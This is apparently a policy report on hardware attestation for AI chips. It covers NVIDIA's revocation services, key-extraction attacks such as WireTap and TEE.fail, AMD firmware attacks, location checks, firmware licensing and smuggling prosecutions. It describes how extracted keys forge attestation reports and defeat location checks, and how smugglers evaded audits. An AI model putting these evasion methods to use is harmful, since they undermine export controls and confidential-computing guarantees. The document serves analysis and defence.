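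A fault at NVIDIA could stop new confidential workloads around the world, even if every GPU was fine. A smaller problem arose in August 2025, when NVIDIA changed how customers send their account keys to the status service in a way that didn't work with older versions of its software. Intel warns that NVIDIA's remote attestation service doesn't guarantee availability to requests without a key, and that the verifier's nonce may expire before the check finishes if a delay lasts too long. It advises customers to build in retries.

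Saving answers is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a verifier saves each answer for the full 24 hours it is valid but asks for a new one after 12. If NVIDIA's server fails, the saved answer for every GPU in regular use will last at least another 12 hours. A dishonest operator who blocked the queries would also have only 12 to 24 hours before the saved answer expired.

A customer could also write its own rule, since NVIDIA's newer toolkit distinguishes a server error from a status that isn't "good". Treating the server error as harmless would be a mistake, because a blocked connection could produce one.

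### Sites without a connection

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier still relies on the company's cloud services. At an air-gapped site, the status query therefore times out and attestation fails.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for such sites that runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of the reference files and status answers. The customer needs an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. Trust Outpost still depends on NVIDIA for its contents, because only NVIDIA can sign new answers.

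Saved answers are hard to use at an air-gapped site. If NVIDIA's answers about GPUs are valid for 24 hours, like the one in its sample, a site with 10,000 GPUs needs at least 10,000 new answers every day. At roughly a kilobyte each, that is only 10 MB, but someone has to carry it in daily. The site would also have to switch off the nonce check, since an answer fetched yesterday can't contain a nonce chosen today. The Intel processors in the same servers need only one delivery a month.

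A site could accept expired answers and bring in new ones once a month. It would then learn of a revocation up to a month late, which may be acceptable if it only wants to check its own hardware. NVIDIA could make this safer by publishing signed revocation lists for its GPU certificates, each list valid for 30 days. One file would then cover the whole site.

### Who can ask for a revocation

Only the CA that issued a certificate, or a party it has authorised, can revoke it. An owner who wants a factory certificate revoked therefore has to persuade NVIDIA, Intel or AMD. A cloud company that loses control of its VLEK seed likewise has to persuade AMD, because AMD signed the certificates.

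NVIDIA's Device Identity Services site (NVIDIA, 2023) has a "Report Compromise" page and lists certificate policies. A certificate policy normally states who may request a revocation, on what grounds and how quickly the CA will act. Intel's 2020 specification defines the format of its revocation lists but not the grounds for putting a machine on them. Before relying on revocation as a protection against theft, an owner should check that the manufacturer's policy covers stolen GPUs as well as stolen keys, and that it accepts requests from someone who bought the GPU through a reseller.

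Stolen keys and stolen GPUs need different proof. A researcher who has extracted a key can prove it by signing a message the manufacturer chooses, so the manufacturer doesn't have to know or trust the researcher. An owner whose GPUs were stolen from a lorry can offer only invoices and a police report, and the manufacturer's records may name a distributor as the buyer. If the manufacturer asked for too little proof, a company could get a competitor's working GPUs revoked. A hold would suit reports of stolen GPUs, because the manufacturer could block the GPUs on the day of the report and lift the hold if the report proved false.

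## What happens when a chip's key is stolen?

A manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a stolen key only after somebody reports the theft, and the chip's owner may not know it happened. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the chip keeps attesting as before while the thief's forged attestations pass the same checks.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers took keys from Intel servers and used them to forge attestation reports. They published the work and ran a bot that forged reports for anyone who asked, so Intel had to decide publicly what to do about a stolen key.

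### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out both attacks by recording memory traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value, and an attacker can use these repetitions to recover a key.

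Intel accepted this weakness to encrypt more memory. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, the stronger encryption in earlier PC processors covered only 512 MB, while the server version covers up to 1 TB.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory |
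| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time to get a key | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Intel key obtained | An SGX attestation key | The Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies attestation keys |
| Result | Forged SGX reports passed Intel's verification library | A forged TDX report passed with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on TEEs. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* confirms the cost of WireTap's equipment and notes that the attacker needs physical access to the server. Earlier researchers had estimated that this kind of attack cost around $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss as something only intelligence agencies would do.

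The PCK is the more valuable of the two Intel keys. Chuang and colleagues could use it to certify an attestation key they had made themselves, then sign reports on any computer, with no protected mode. Their forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements. A customer who compared them with approved values would have caught the forgery, but a forger can just as easily fill in the approved values.

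On the AMD machine, the researchers took a signing key from ordinary encryption software inside a protected virtual machine. This breaks the virtual machine's confidentiality, but the stolen key isn't AMD's VCEK and can't be used to forge AMD attestation reports.

The researchers also tested services that rely on these reports. Secret, a blockchain network for private transactions, gives every participating server the same master key. With WireTap, the researchers joined its test network on a forged report and received the seed that the servers share. In TEE.fail, they took a Secret server's own private key from its protected memory and used it to get the master key. Revoking a server's certificate afterwards wouldn't stop a thief who has the master key, because the thief no longer needs to attest.

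### Passing the GPU check with someone else's GPU

The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the stolen keys can also compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection. The researchers did not extract a key from a GPU to do this.

In a normal setup, software inside the protected virtual machine requests the GPU's report. The customer trusts that software because the processor's report contains the software's hash. The GPU's report identifies the GPU and its firmware but has no field for the server the GPU is plugged into.

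Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, the customer could no longer be sure what software had collected the GPU's report. They passed off a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, using dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TDX. Two applications built on dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran with no protection.

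If the hospital had rented such a machine, its key server would have received two good reports and released the key to the patient records. The nonce wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since a real GPU elsewhere can sign a new one.

NVIDIA had no stolen key to revoke. It could have revoked the certificate of the GPU that supplied the report, but an attacker could then switch to another GPU, and the revoked one might belong to a cloud company that had done nothing wrong.

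A GPU's own key is probably harder to extract. Gu and colleagues inferred that only a security processor inside the H100 can read it, so an interposer on the server's memory wouldn't capture it. Nobody has shown that it is safe from other physical attacks.

### How Intel and AMD responded

Both companies had already excluded this sort of attack from what their products protect against. Intel cited its own 2021 paper, which explained that the memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It took the same position on Battering RAM, a related attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham that alters memory traffic as well as reading it. For Battering RAM, however, Intel could recommend an integrity setting on its newer processors.

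On 28 October, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list of affected hardware and kept the exclusion. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't fix the encryption of current processors with a microcode update.

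The companies have a fair point about servers in a large cloud provider's data centre. An outsider would have to get past guards and locked doors, open a running server, fit the board and come back for the results, which is why the Ritual engineer calls the attack "loud". But some TEE networks let strangers contribute servers from anywhere, and they use attestation because they don't trust the person who has the machine.

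After the key became public, Intel updated its revocation lists in November so that the bot's forgeries would fail. It asked everyone who runs a verifier to make sure that their copy of the Platform CA's list, which covers multi-processor servers, dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the paper came out.

Along with the bot, the researchers had supplied a sample verification tool that contained a saved copy of the old list. Intel warned that the tool would keep accepting the forgeries.

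Other verifiers had the same problem for a while. Intel's lists last 30 days, so one downloaded on the morning of 9 November could have stayed valid until early December. A verifier that never checks the date on its list would accept the forgeries indefinitely.

### What revoking one key achieves

The November update stopped one bot but did not fix the flaw that had exposed the key, and that flaw will last as long as the hardware does. Anyone with a similar server and the equipment can extract another key that isn't on any revocation list.

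Suppose a thief has taken keys from 20 servers and uses one until Intel notices and revokes it. He still has 19 and has learned roughly how much use it takes to get caught. If he uses each key sparingly, Intel may never notice, because customers check reports themselves without sending them to Intel. A verifier that kept records might spot one machine identity in two places at once, but only if both the thief and the rightful owner sent it reports.

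The thief may not need a second server. The November notice concerns platform certificates, not individual processors, so the thief could factory-reset the same server and register it under new keys. To shut out a server that the thief owns, Intel would have to revoke its processors too.

Intel could also use its version data to declare every affected processor untrustworthy. But no fixed version exists, so every server of those generations would fail attestation, including physically guarded ones. Intel has left their status as "UpToDate", which means that a machine has all of Intel's updates, but a customer might misread it as meaning that the machine is secure.

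Customers therefore have to decide which machines to accept. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of processors known to be in physically secure places, and Intel similarly advises that an owner can identify the platform certificates it holds. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had such controls on who could join or added them, some with the help of Proof of Cloud, a registry of machines that witnesses have seen in a data centre. The essay was written by someone whose employer needs these systems to work, yet it concludes that a valid report alone is no longer enough.

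### Keys stolen before the sale

An approved list doesn't help if somebody copied the key before the machine went on the list. Elod pointed out on Intel's support forum (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*) that a thief could take keys from second-hand processors months or years before their next owner installs them. Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take, and whether an owner could inspect a server, lock it up and be sure of its key from then on. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

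A factory reset partly addresses the risk of a stolen key. A buyer who physically secures a multi-processor server, resets it and registers it again gets a PCK that didn't exist when the previous owner had the machine. The buyer can then choose to approve only that new identity.

The old certificate remains valid elsewhere, though, until it expires or Intel revokes it. A thief with the old PCK could keep using it to pass as a healthy Intel server with other people's verifiers. The buyer loses nothing from this, so has little reason to report it, and may have no evidence of a theft.

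An accelerator with a fused device secret has no equivalent reset. If someone copied the secret of a used GPU, each new owner would get the same compromised key.

### Flaws that affect a whole batch

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks require work on each machine separately. A flaw in how a whole product line makes or stores its keys is worse for the issuer, who can't deal with the affected chips one at a time.

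The best-documented case involves identity cards. In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library in security chips made by Infineon chose its RSA keys badly. RSA depends on two secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, whose product is public. To save time, the library built each prime in the form

$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

where $M$ is a fixed product of small primes and only $k$ and $a$ vary. This left far fewer possibilities than there should have been. The weakness, known as ROCA, let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one without touching the chip. The researchers estimated that a 2048-bit key, the length on Estonia's identity cards, would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing.

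Estonia had issued roughly 750,000 cards with the flawed chips since October 2014, in a country of 1.3 million people. Its citizens use the cards to sign contracts and vote online. Breaking one card would have cost $20,000 to $40,000, and breaking all of them $15 billion to $30 billion, but a criminal would need to break only one rich person's card. The government knew of no misuse, but it suspended the certificates of all the affected cards at the end of 3 November 2017. Holders had until the end of March 2018 to replace the certificates, either at a police office or at home with a card reader.

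Estonia had two advantages that a GPU manufacturer might lack. First, the faulty primes leave a pattern that anyone can detect in the public key, so it was clear which cards were weak, whereas an Intel server whose PCK has been copied looks like any other. Second, the cards could generate a new key for elliptic-curve signatures, which the flaw didn't affect, so Estonia replaced the certificates without replacing the cards.

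Suppose a line of accelerators generated its device secrets with a faulty random number generator, so an attacker could guess them. Switching to a new algorithm wouldn't help, because the new keys would come from the same weak secret, which is stored in fuses and can't be replaced. The owner of a Caliptra chip could get a sound local identity key by programming the owner fuses, but the manufacturer's certificate covers the device identity key, which the attacker can guess. Outsiders would have to take the owner's word for the new key, and the manufacturer would have to revoke the whole batch, much as Google had to when Android's shared factory keys leaked.

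Intel faced a smaller problem of this kind in 2026. On 31 March, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake processor, a low-power chip for cheap PCs. Intel (2026) explains that this key decrypts the SGX key specific to each device. According to CyberMaterial's report on an earlier stage of the research, the researcher, Mark Ermolov, said that all chips of one microarchitecture share the wrapping key. If so, anyone who has it can decrypt the SGX key of any such chip after reading the encrypted key out of that chip. Caliptra's encrypted seeds have the same weakness, because every chip in a class has the same decryption key.

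Intel concluded that the work extended attacks it had already addressed, on machines that lacked recent updates and recommended settings. The advisory, Intel (2022), originally covered an older flaw. Since April 2026 it has also listed this one, as the use of a default cryptographic key, with medium severity and no further fixes planned. Intel announced only "informational changes" to its attestation service, for one of the two affected processor versions, so that results refer to the advisory. The practical stakes were low because those chips don't run AI servers and Intel says that TDX is unaffected. Revoking every affected PC would also have penalized many owners because of one researcher's claim.

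### Attacks on AMD processors in 2026

The 2025 attackers needed physical access to the server. Several attacks published since then need only control of the server's software, which a dishonest cloud administrator can exercise remotely.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how a malicious administrator can misdirect traffic inside an AMD processor so that its secure co-processor sets up the protected mode incorrectly. The administrator could then read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Because the attack works by misdirecting traffic, there may be no stolen key for AMD to revoke. The remedy is a firmware fix and a higher minimum firmware version.

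Fixes can take months to reach server makers. The Hacker News (2026) covers two more attacks on AMD's protected mode, Mior and Skyfall, which also work from software. AMD lists updates for both dated 12 August, but plans to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. In September, the same outlet reported DDRop, another attack, which affects both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

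A fourth result is the most relevant to stolen keys. In January 2026, researchers told AMD that they could use a flaw in old firmware to run their own code on the secure co-processor and extract the root seed of the VCEK, without physical access. The VCEK changes with the firmware, so a stolen VCEK stops being useful once customers require a newer version. But a thief who has the seed can also calculate the keys for newer versions, so raising the minimum version wouldn't be enough. AMD or the relying party would have to identify and reject that particular chip.

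### Location checks and other uses of the key

A copied key undermines every check based on attestation, including a proposed check of where a chip is, for example whether an accelerator sold to Malaysia is still there. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from within

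$$200{,}000 \times \frac{0.010}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

Timing a chip's reply to a nonce catches an operator who forwards the nonce to a chip in another country, because the detour takes too long, but it doesn't catch one who has copied the chip's key. If the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, he can leave a cheap computer there with the copied key to reply to every nonce on time, and move the accelerator wherever he likes.

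The physical-access exclusion is also much less reassuring for location checks. A cloud customer can choose a provider with guarded buildings, but in a location check the suspect has the chip and can open it in private for as long as he wants. An endorsement signed by the owner is also worthless, because the owner is the suspect.

When every chip has its own key, a smuggler has to extract each key separately. If extracting a key from a GPU ever took 15 minutes, as it did with TEE.fail, 1,000 GPUs would take one technician 250 hours, or about six weeks of work. That labor would cost little compared with the chips. A flaw shared by a whole batch, like ROCA, would let the smuggler get the keys without opening the GPUs.

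A location check could also require a calculation that only a working accelerator could finish in time. The operator would then have to keep an accelerator in Malaysia, though not necessarily the one he bought.

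## What would revoking a smuggled chip's certificate stop it from doing?

Revoking a GPU's certificate changes how other people's verifiers treat the chip but has no effect on how it runs, because those verifiers check the certificate and the GPU doesn't. The chip calculates as fast as before, and an owner who never attests it might not learn of the revocation.

The effect therefore depends on what the owner needs from other people. These answers are inferences from how attestation works:

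| What the owner wants to do | Would revocation stop it? |
|---|---|
| Sell confidential computing to outside customers | Yes, if their verifiers check for revocation, as NVIDIA's does by default |
| Rent the chip out through a cloud company or marketplace | Only if that company attests the hardware it offers |
| Get support from the manufacturer | It could, if the manufacturer challenged the chip before helping |
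| Run licensed software | Only if the software's maker demands an attestation before unlocking it |
| Install newer firmware | Probably not, since NVIDIA signs each release for a whole product line and anyone could pass on a copy |
| Train models in a closed data centre | No |

The last row matters most for export controls, because a laboratory that trains its own models on its own hardware doesn't have to prove anything. Controls on cloud companies have the same gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of enforcement methods, notes that providers can already refuse service to customers who break the rules, but that this doesn't affect chips on the owner's premises.

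Revoking a smuggled chip's certificate would add little to NVIDIA's refusal to support it, except a more reliable way to recognise the chip than its label. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* reports that, after the Super Micro indictment, NVIDIA said it gives smuggled systems no service or support. Jacobs's *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* reports NVIDIA's claim that such shipments are often short-lived because the servers get no official updates. NVIDIA argues that smuggled systems are therefore a bad purchase, but workshops in Shenzhen already repair banned H100s, and a closed cluster can keep running the software it arrived with.

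### From a missing chip to a rejected one

For revocation to have any effect, all of this has to happen:

1. Somebody discovers that a chip isn't where it should be.
2. The manufacturer uses its factory records to match the chip's serial number to a public key.
3. It revokes the certificate for that key.
4. Verifiers fetch the new status.
5. Somebody asks the chip for an attestation report.

Steps 3 and 4 are the easy ones. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting a US bill on chip smuggling, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. A revocation list covering all of them would take only 5.6 MB at 40 bytes per entry. Step 5 never happens in a closed data centre, but recent prosecutions suggest that most cases would not have got past step 1.

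In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits as the Southeast Asian company's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants worked to lift the holds. One also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers.

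The Department of Justice alleges that the defendants used replicas in audits, including one in August 2025. The Commerce Department's inspection followed in December. An honest auditor with a verifier could have exposed the scheme in August, but a complicit one could have skipped the test or accepted a relayed answer.

Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and they announced the charges ten months later. That delay is much longer than the day or month that verifiers might take to fetch a new certificate status. At the price of about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the estimate for 2024, $510 million would buy 10,000 to 14,000 GPUs, or somewhat fewer because the servers' price also covers their other parts.

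The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) describes another case, in which a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors allege that related buyers posed as customers in the United States or in countries that need no licence. Workers at US warehouses then allegedly replaced the NVIDIA labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers listed the GPUs as generic computer parts.

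Customs officers who seized one of these GPUs could still have traced its first buyer through its key. But the key wouldn't have alerted anyone to the smuggling, because the sale looked normal in NVIDIA's records and the buyer had no reason to report anything missing.

Smugglers can also get help from insiders at the companies that keep the records. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at NVIDIA and two Super Micro employees, over forged documents for illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. An insider with access to the factory records could do more harm by linking a diverted chip's serial number to the wrong key.

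Once investigators identify a front company, they can get the serial numbers of the chips it ordered, and the manufacturer could revoke all of those chips' certificates. This could affect an innocent buyer who acquired some of the chips second-hand. It would also warn the smugglers, who can look up their own chips' status like anyone else. Investigators might prefer to leave the certificates valid for a while, because each query to NVIDIA's status service about one of those chips would reveal which account was checking it.

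### Licences that run out

Several researchers propose making chips stop working unless they keep receiving permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that nobody can reliably send a smuggled chip a signal to switch off, because it may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Withholding permission works wherever the chip is.

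The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed one such system in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A security module on every high-performance data-centre chip would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. Researchers at RAND, another think tank, proposed a similar mechanism called offline licensing.

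Licences could also limit a chip without stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares them to temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computing. When that amount is used up, the chip would shut down or continue at reduced capacity.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that needs only new firmware:

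1. When the chip starts or uses up its allowance, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that a regulator signed it, and that its number is higher than that of any licence already used.
3. It records the number, so nobody can use the licence again, and adds the permitted clock cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works and halts at zero.

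Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles. On a chip running at 1.5 GHz, that would last

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 667{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or just under eight days. The chip needs no network connection. Its owner could email a list of chip identifiers to the regulator and carry the licence files back on a USB stick.

The chip needs to keep a record of used licences that its owner can't rewrite, and the obvious way is to use fuses. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At one bit per licence, weekly licences would take up 260 bits over five years and monthly ones 60. A chip with 100 spare bits could therefore use monthly licences but not weekly ones, so a smuggled chip could run for up to a month after the regulator cut it off. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a fresh random number each time it starts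 and wait for a signed reply, which wouldn't require a record of used licences.

Current chips may be able to support this. Petrie's design relies on firmware signature checks, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory, and NVIDIA's product brief implies that the H100 has all three. He estimated that a company could write a robust version in about six months and deploy it within a year. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA had many of the necessary features, but estimated that securing them against attackers would take 18 months to four years.

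However, nobody can make the owner of a smuggled H100 install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making warranties and future purchases depend on it, but neither would persuade someone who has the chip illegally. For new chips, the factory could install the licensing firmware and set the fuses to reject anything older. Firmware licensing would therefore apply mainly to chips that haven't been sold yet. One signed release with a security hole could also let owners bypass licensing on every chip whose fuses still accept that release.

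Owners could save up licences to use after the regulator cut them off, so Petrie suggests that chips sign a report proving they have used their old licences before they get new ones. The regulator would still need the chip's certificate to check the signature. A smuggler who had extracted the device identity key could forge this report, just as he could fake a location check.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

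Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, spreads the check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, placed among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data, and has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random nonce, the owner passes it to the authoriser, and the authoriser returns a licence signed for that nonce alone. When the allowance runs out, the block stops performing its function and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

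Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie expects that the most common tools for editing finished chips are too coarse for the features on advanced accelerators.

The design also avoids the weakness that exposed Intel's keys in 2025. A block contains only the authoriser's public key, so reading its contents does not help an attacker sign a licence. A quantum computer could still derive the private key from the public key, so Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, some with post-quantum signatures and some with no cryptography.

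These blocks are part of the silicon, so existing chips cannot get them through an update. Petrie points out that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and new accelerators take even longer to replace old ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this kind of enforcement as still largely theoretical.

A 2024 memo on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website proposes that chips enforce more than a licence. Certified firmware would check a chip's work against rules that several countries set together, such as a cap on the size of a computation. This system would face the same physical attacks and have more complicated code to protect.

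### What could go wrong for lawful owners

Revoking the wrong certificate can interrupt a confidential workload. A failure in a licensing system could stop all work on the chip, even if its owner has done nothing wrong.

If a data centre loses its connection to the authoriser, its chips stop when their allowances run out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. This wouldn't help much after a power cut, because the security blocks lose their allowances when they lose power, and every chip would need new licences to restart. If each licence were a 64-byte signature, a site with 10,000 GPUs and 10,000 blocks on each would need 6.4 GB of them, which is easy to send over a network but awkward to deliver if the network is also down.

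An attacker who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's signing key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each extra copy gives a thief another target.

A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences. In the firmware design, the matching public key is stored in the firmware, so lawful owners could switch to a new key with an update, but a smuggler would keep the old one. In the embedded design, the public key is wired into the chip and can't be replaced, so the stolen key would unlock those chips permanently. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

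Customers may also object to buying hardware that someone else can turn off. NVIDIA's slogan, as CAIS Action Fund quotes it, is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CNAS argues that licensing needs neither secret monitoring nor hidden access. That is true, but a licensing system still lets its operator disable a customer's chips, and a foreign government might not care whether the mechanism was documented. A House committee approved the US bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill avoids the issue by not requiring a kill switch, so a location check could show that a chip had moved, but the chip would keep working.

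### One smuggled server or thousands

| Measure | Smuggler with one eight-GPU server | Smuggler with thousands of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked certificate | Can't sell attested computing, but can do private work | Almost no effect on training in a closed data centre |
| Firmware licence | Probably effective, unless someone sells unlocked chips | Could fail if a lab finds a repeatable attack |
| Embedded off-switch | Very likely effective | Probably the strongest barrier, but only on future chips |

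Someone with one server is more likely than a larger operation to need outside help or customers, so they might lose some income if their chips' certificates were revoked. They also have little reason to pay for a hardware laboratory to unlock eight GPUs, so even an imperfect firmware licence is a reasonable barrier. But they could buy GPUs that a larger operation had already unlocked.

The larger smuggler can afford a laboratory to attack the firmware licence. If the attack destroyed one GPU in ten, a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would lose 1,000, worth $36 million to $50 million at the earlier prices. A buyer who couldn't get accelerators any other way might accept that loss. Petrie expects physical attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, and the firmware design's value against a large smuggler depends on his being right. CNAS warns that commercial chip security generally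 isn't built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly predicts that chips would need hardening during manufacture and that mechanisms able to resist adversaries may be difficult to design.

The embedded off-switch is meant to stop this larger smuggler. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats a government that attacks the chips openly as a harder case, since it may have people inside the companies that design and make them.

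A large smuggler may not need to attack the hardware. In the Super Micro case, the front company allegedly had purchase orders, leases and a warehouse full of replicas. It could have used the same evidence to apply for licences, then sent the licence files to China, where the real servers would have kept working. Any licensing system that relies on paperwork and visual inspections has the same weakness as revocation at step 1.

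Licensing would make more difference than revocation once the scheme was discovered. If the regulator stopped issuing licences, chips that needed a new one every week would stop working within about a week, unless their owner had stockpiled licences, whereas chips with revoked certificates could continue training for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours firmware features such as licensing and expects them to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but still regards export controls as necessary. The H100s already in China would keep working because their firmware does not require a licence.

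## Who would decide to revoke a diverted chip, and who would have to enforce it?

Suppose a company exports an AI chip to a data centre in Malaysia under a US licence, and investigators later find evidence that it is running in Shenzhen. For revocation to work, someone has to decide that the chip was diverted, the issuer has to publish a revocation, and customers, repairers and cloud companies have to refuse to deal with the chip.

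When a key is stolen, the manufacturer can handle the first two steps alone, because a signature made with the stolen key is proof that anyone can check. Diversion is harder to establish because it depends on the terms of a licence, who owns the chip and where it is. The US Commerce Department can rule on those questions but can't publish the revocation, because the manufacturer holds the key needed to sign it.

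### What each party can see and refuse

| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse | What US export law requires of it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The first sale, the factory's list of keys, queries to its status service | To keep the certificate valid, to repair, to sell more | Export licences; no servicing of a chip it knows someone exported illegally |
| Server maker | Which accelerators it put in which server, and the server's buyer | Warranty work, spare parts, new sales | Export licences; no knowing service |
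| Cloud operator | Its own chips and its tenants' accounts | To buy or host the chip, to accept a tenant | No knowing use or purchase; new Commerce rules on remote access |
| Software supplier | The customer's account, and the chip's key if the software asks for attestation | Licences, downloads, support | No knowing service |
| US government | Licence applications, inspections, seized hardware | Export licences | It enforces the rules above |

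The entries about knowledge come from General Prohibition Ten in the US Export Administration Regulations. Among other things, it bars anyone from buying, selling, storing, using or servicing an item if they know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. NVIDIA therefore can't lawfully repair a GPU that it knows someone smuggled. It is less clear whether signing a "good" status answer for that GPU's certificate would count as servicing the GPU. NVIDIA could argue that it is only telling the customer who asked that it hasn't revoked the certificate.

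US export regulations work mainly through export licences, for which there is no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The regulations don't mention chip certificates, so US export law neither requires a manufacturer to revoke a diverted chip's certificate nor forbids it.

Other laws could still make revocation expensive for the manufacturer. An owner might sue over a mistaken revocation, although a second-hand buyer usually has no contract with the manufacturer. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who help carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. A manufacturer with staff and sales in China might face such a claim if it revoked a Chinese owner's certificate.

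Relying parties don't have to enforce a revocation either. The hospital in the earlier example would reject a revoked GPU because NVIDIA's verifier does so by default, but the hospital could change that setting.

Manufacturers may soon know more about where their chips are. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. It said the software, introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A front company could install it on some servers and leave it off the ones it planned to ship onward, so NVIDIA would have to compare the software's count with its sales records.

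### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the US bill that comes closest to assigning these jobs. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It would also have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

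Representative Bill Huizenga's version for the House defence bill, U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, is longer and gives Commerce more discretion. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The mechanism could be any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
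- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that controls their operation, repair and disposal, or from another entity that Commerce considers reliable
- a location check that times a signal to a trusted server
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

A chip could therefore comply without ever signing anything. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The replicas in the Super Micro case suggest this is a serious gap.

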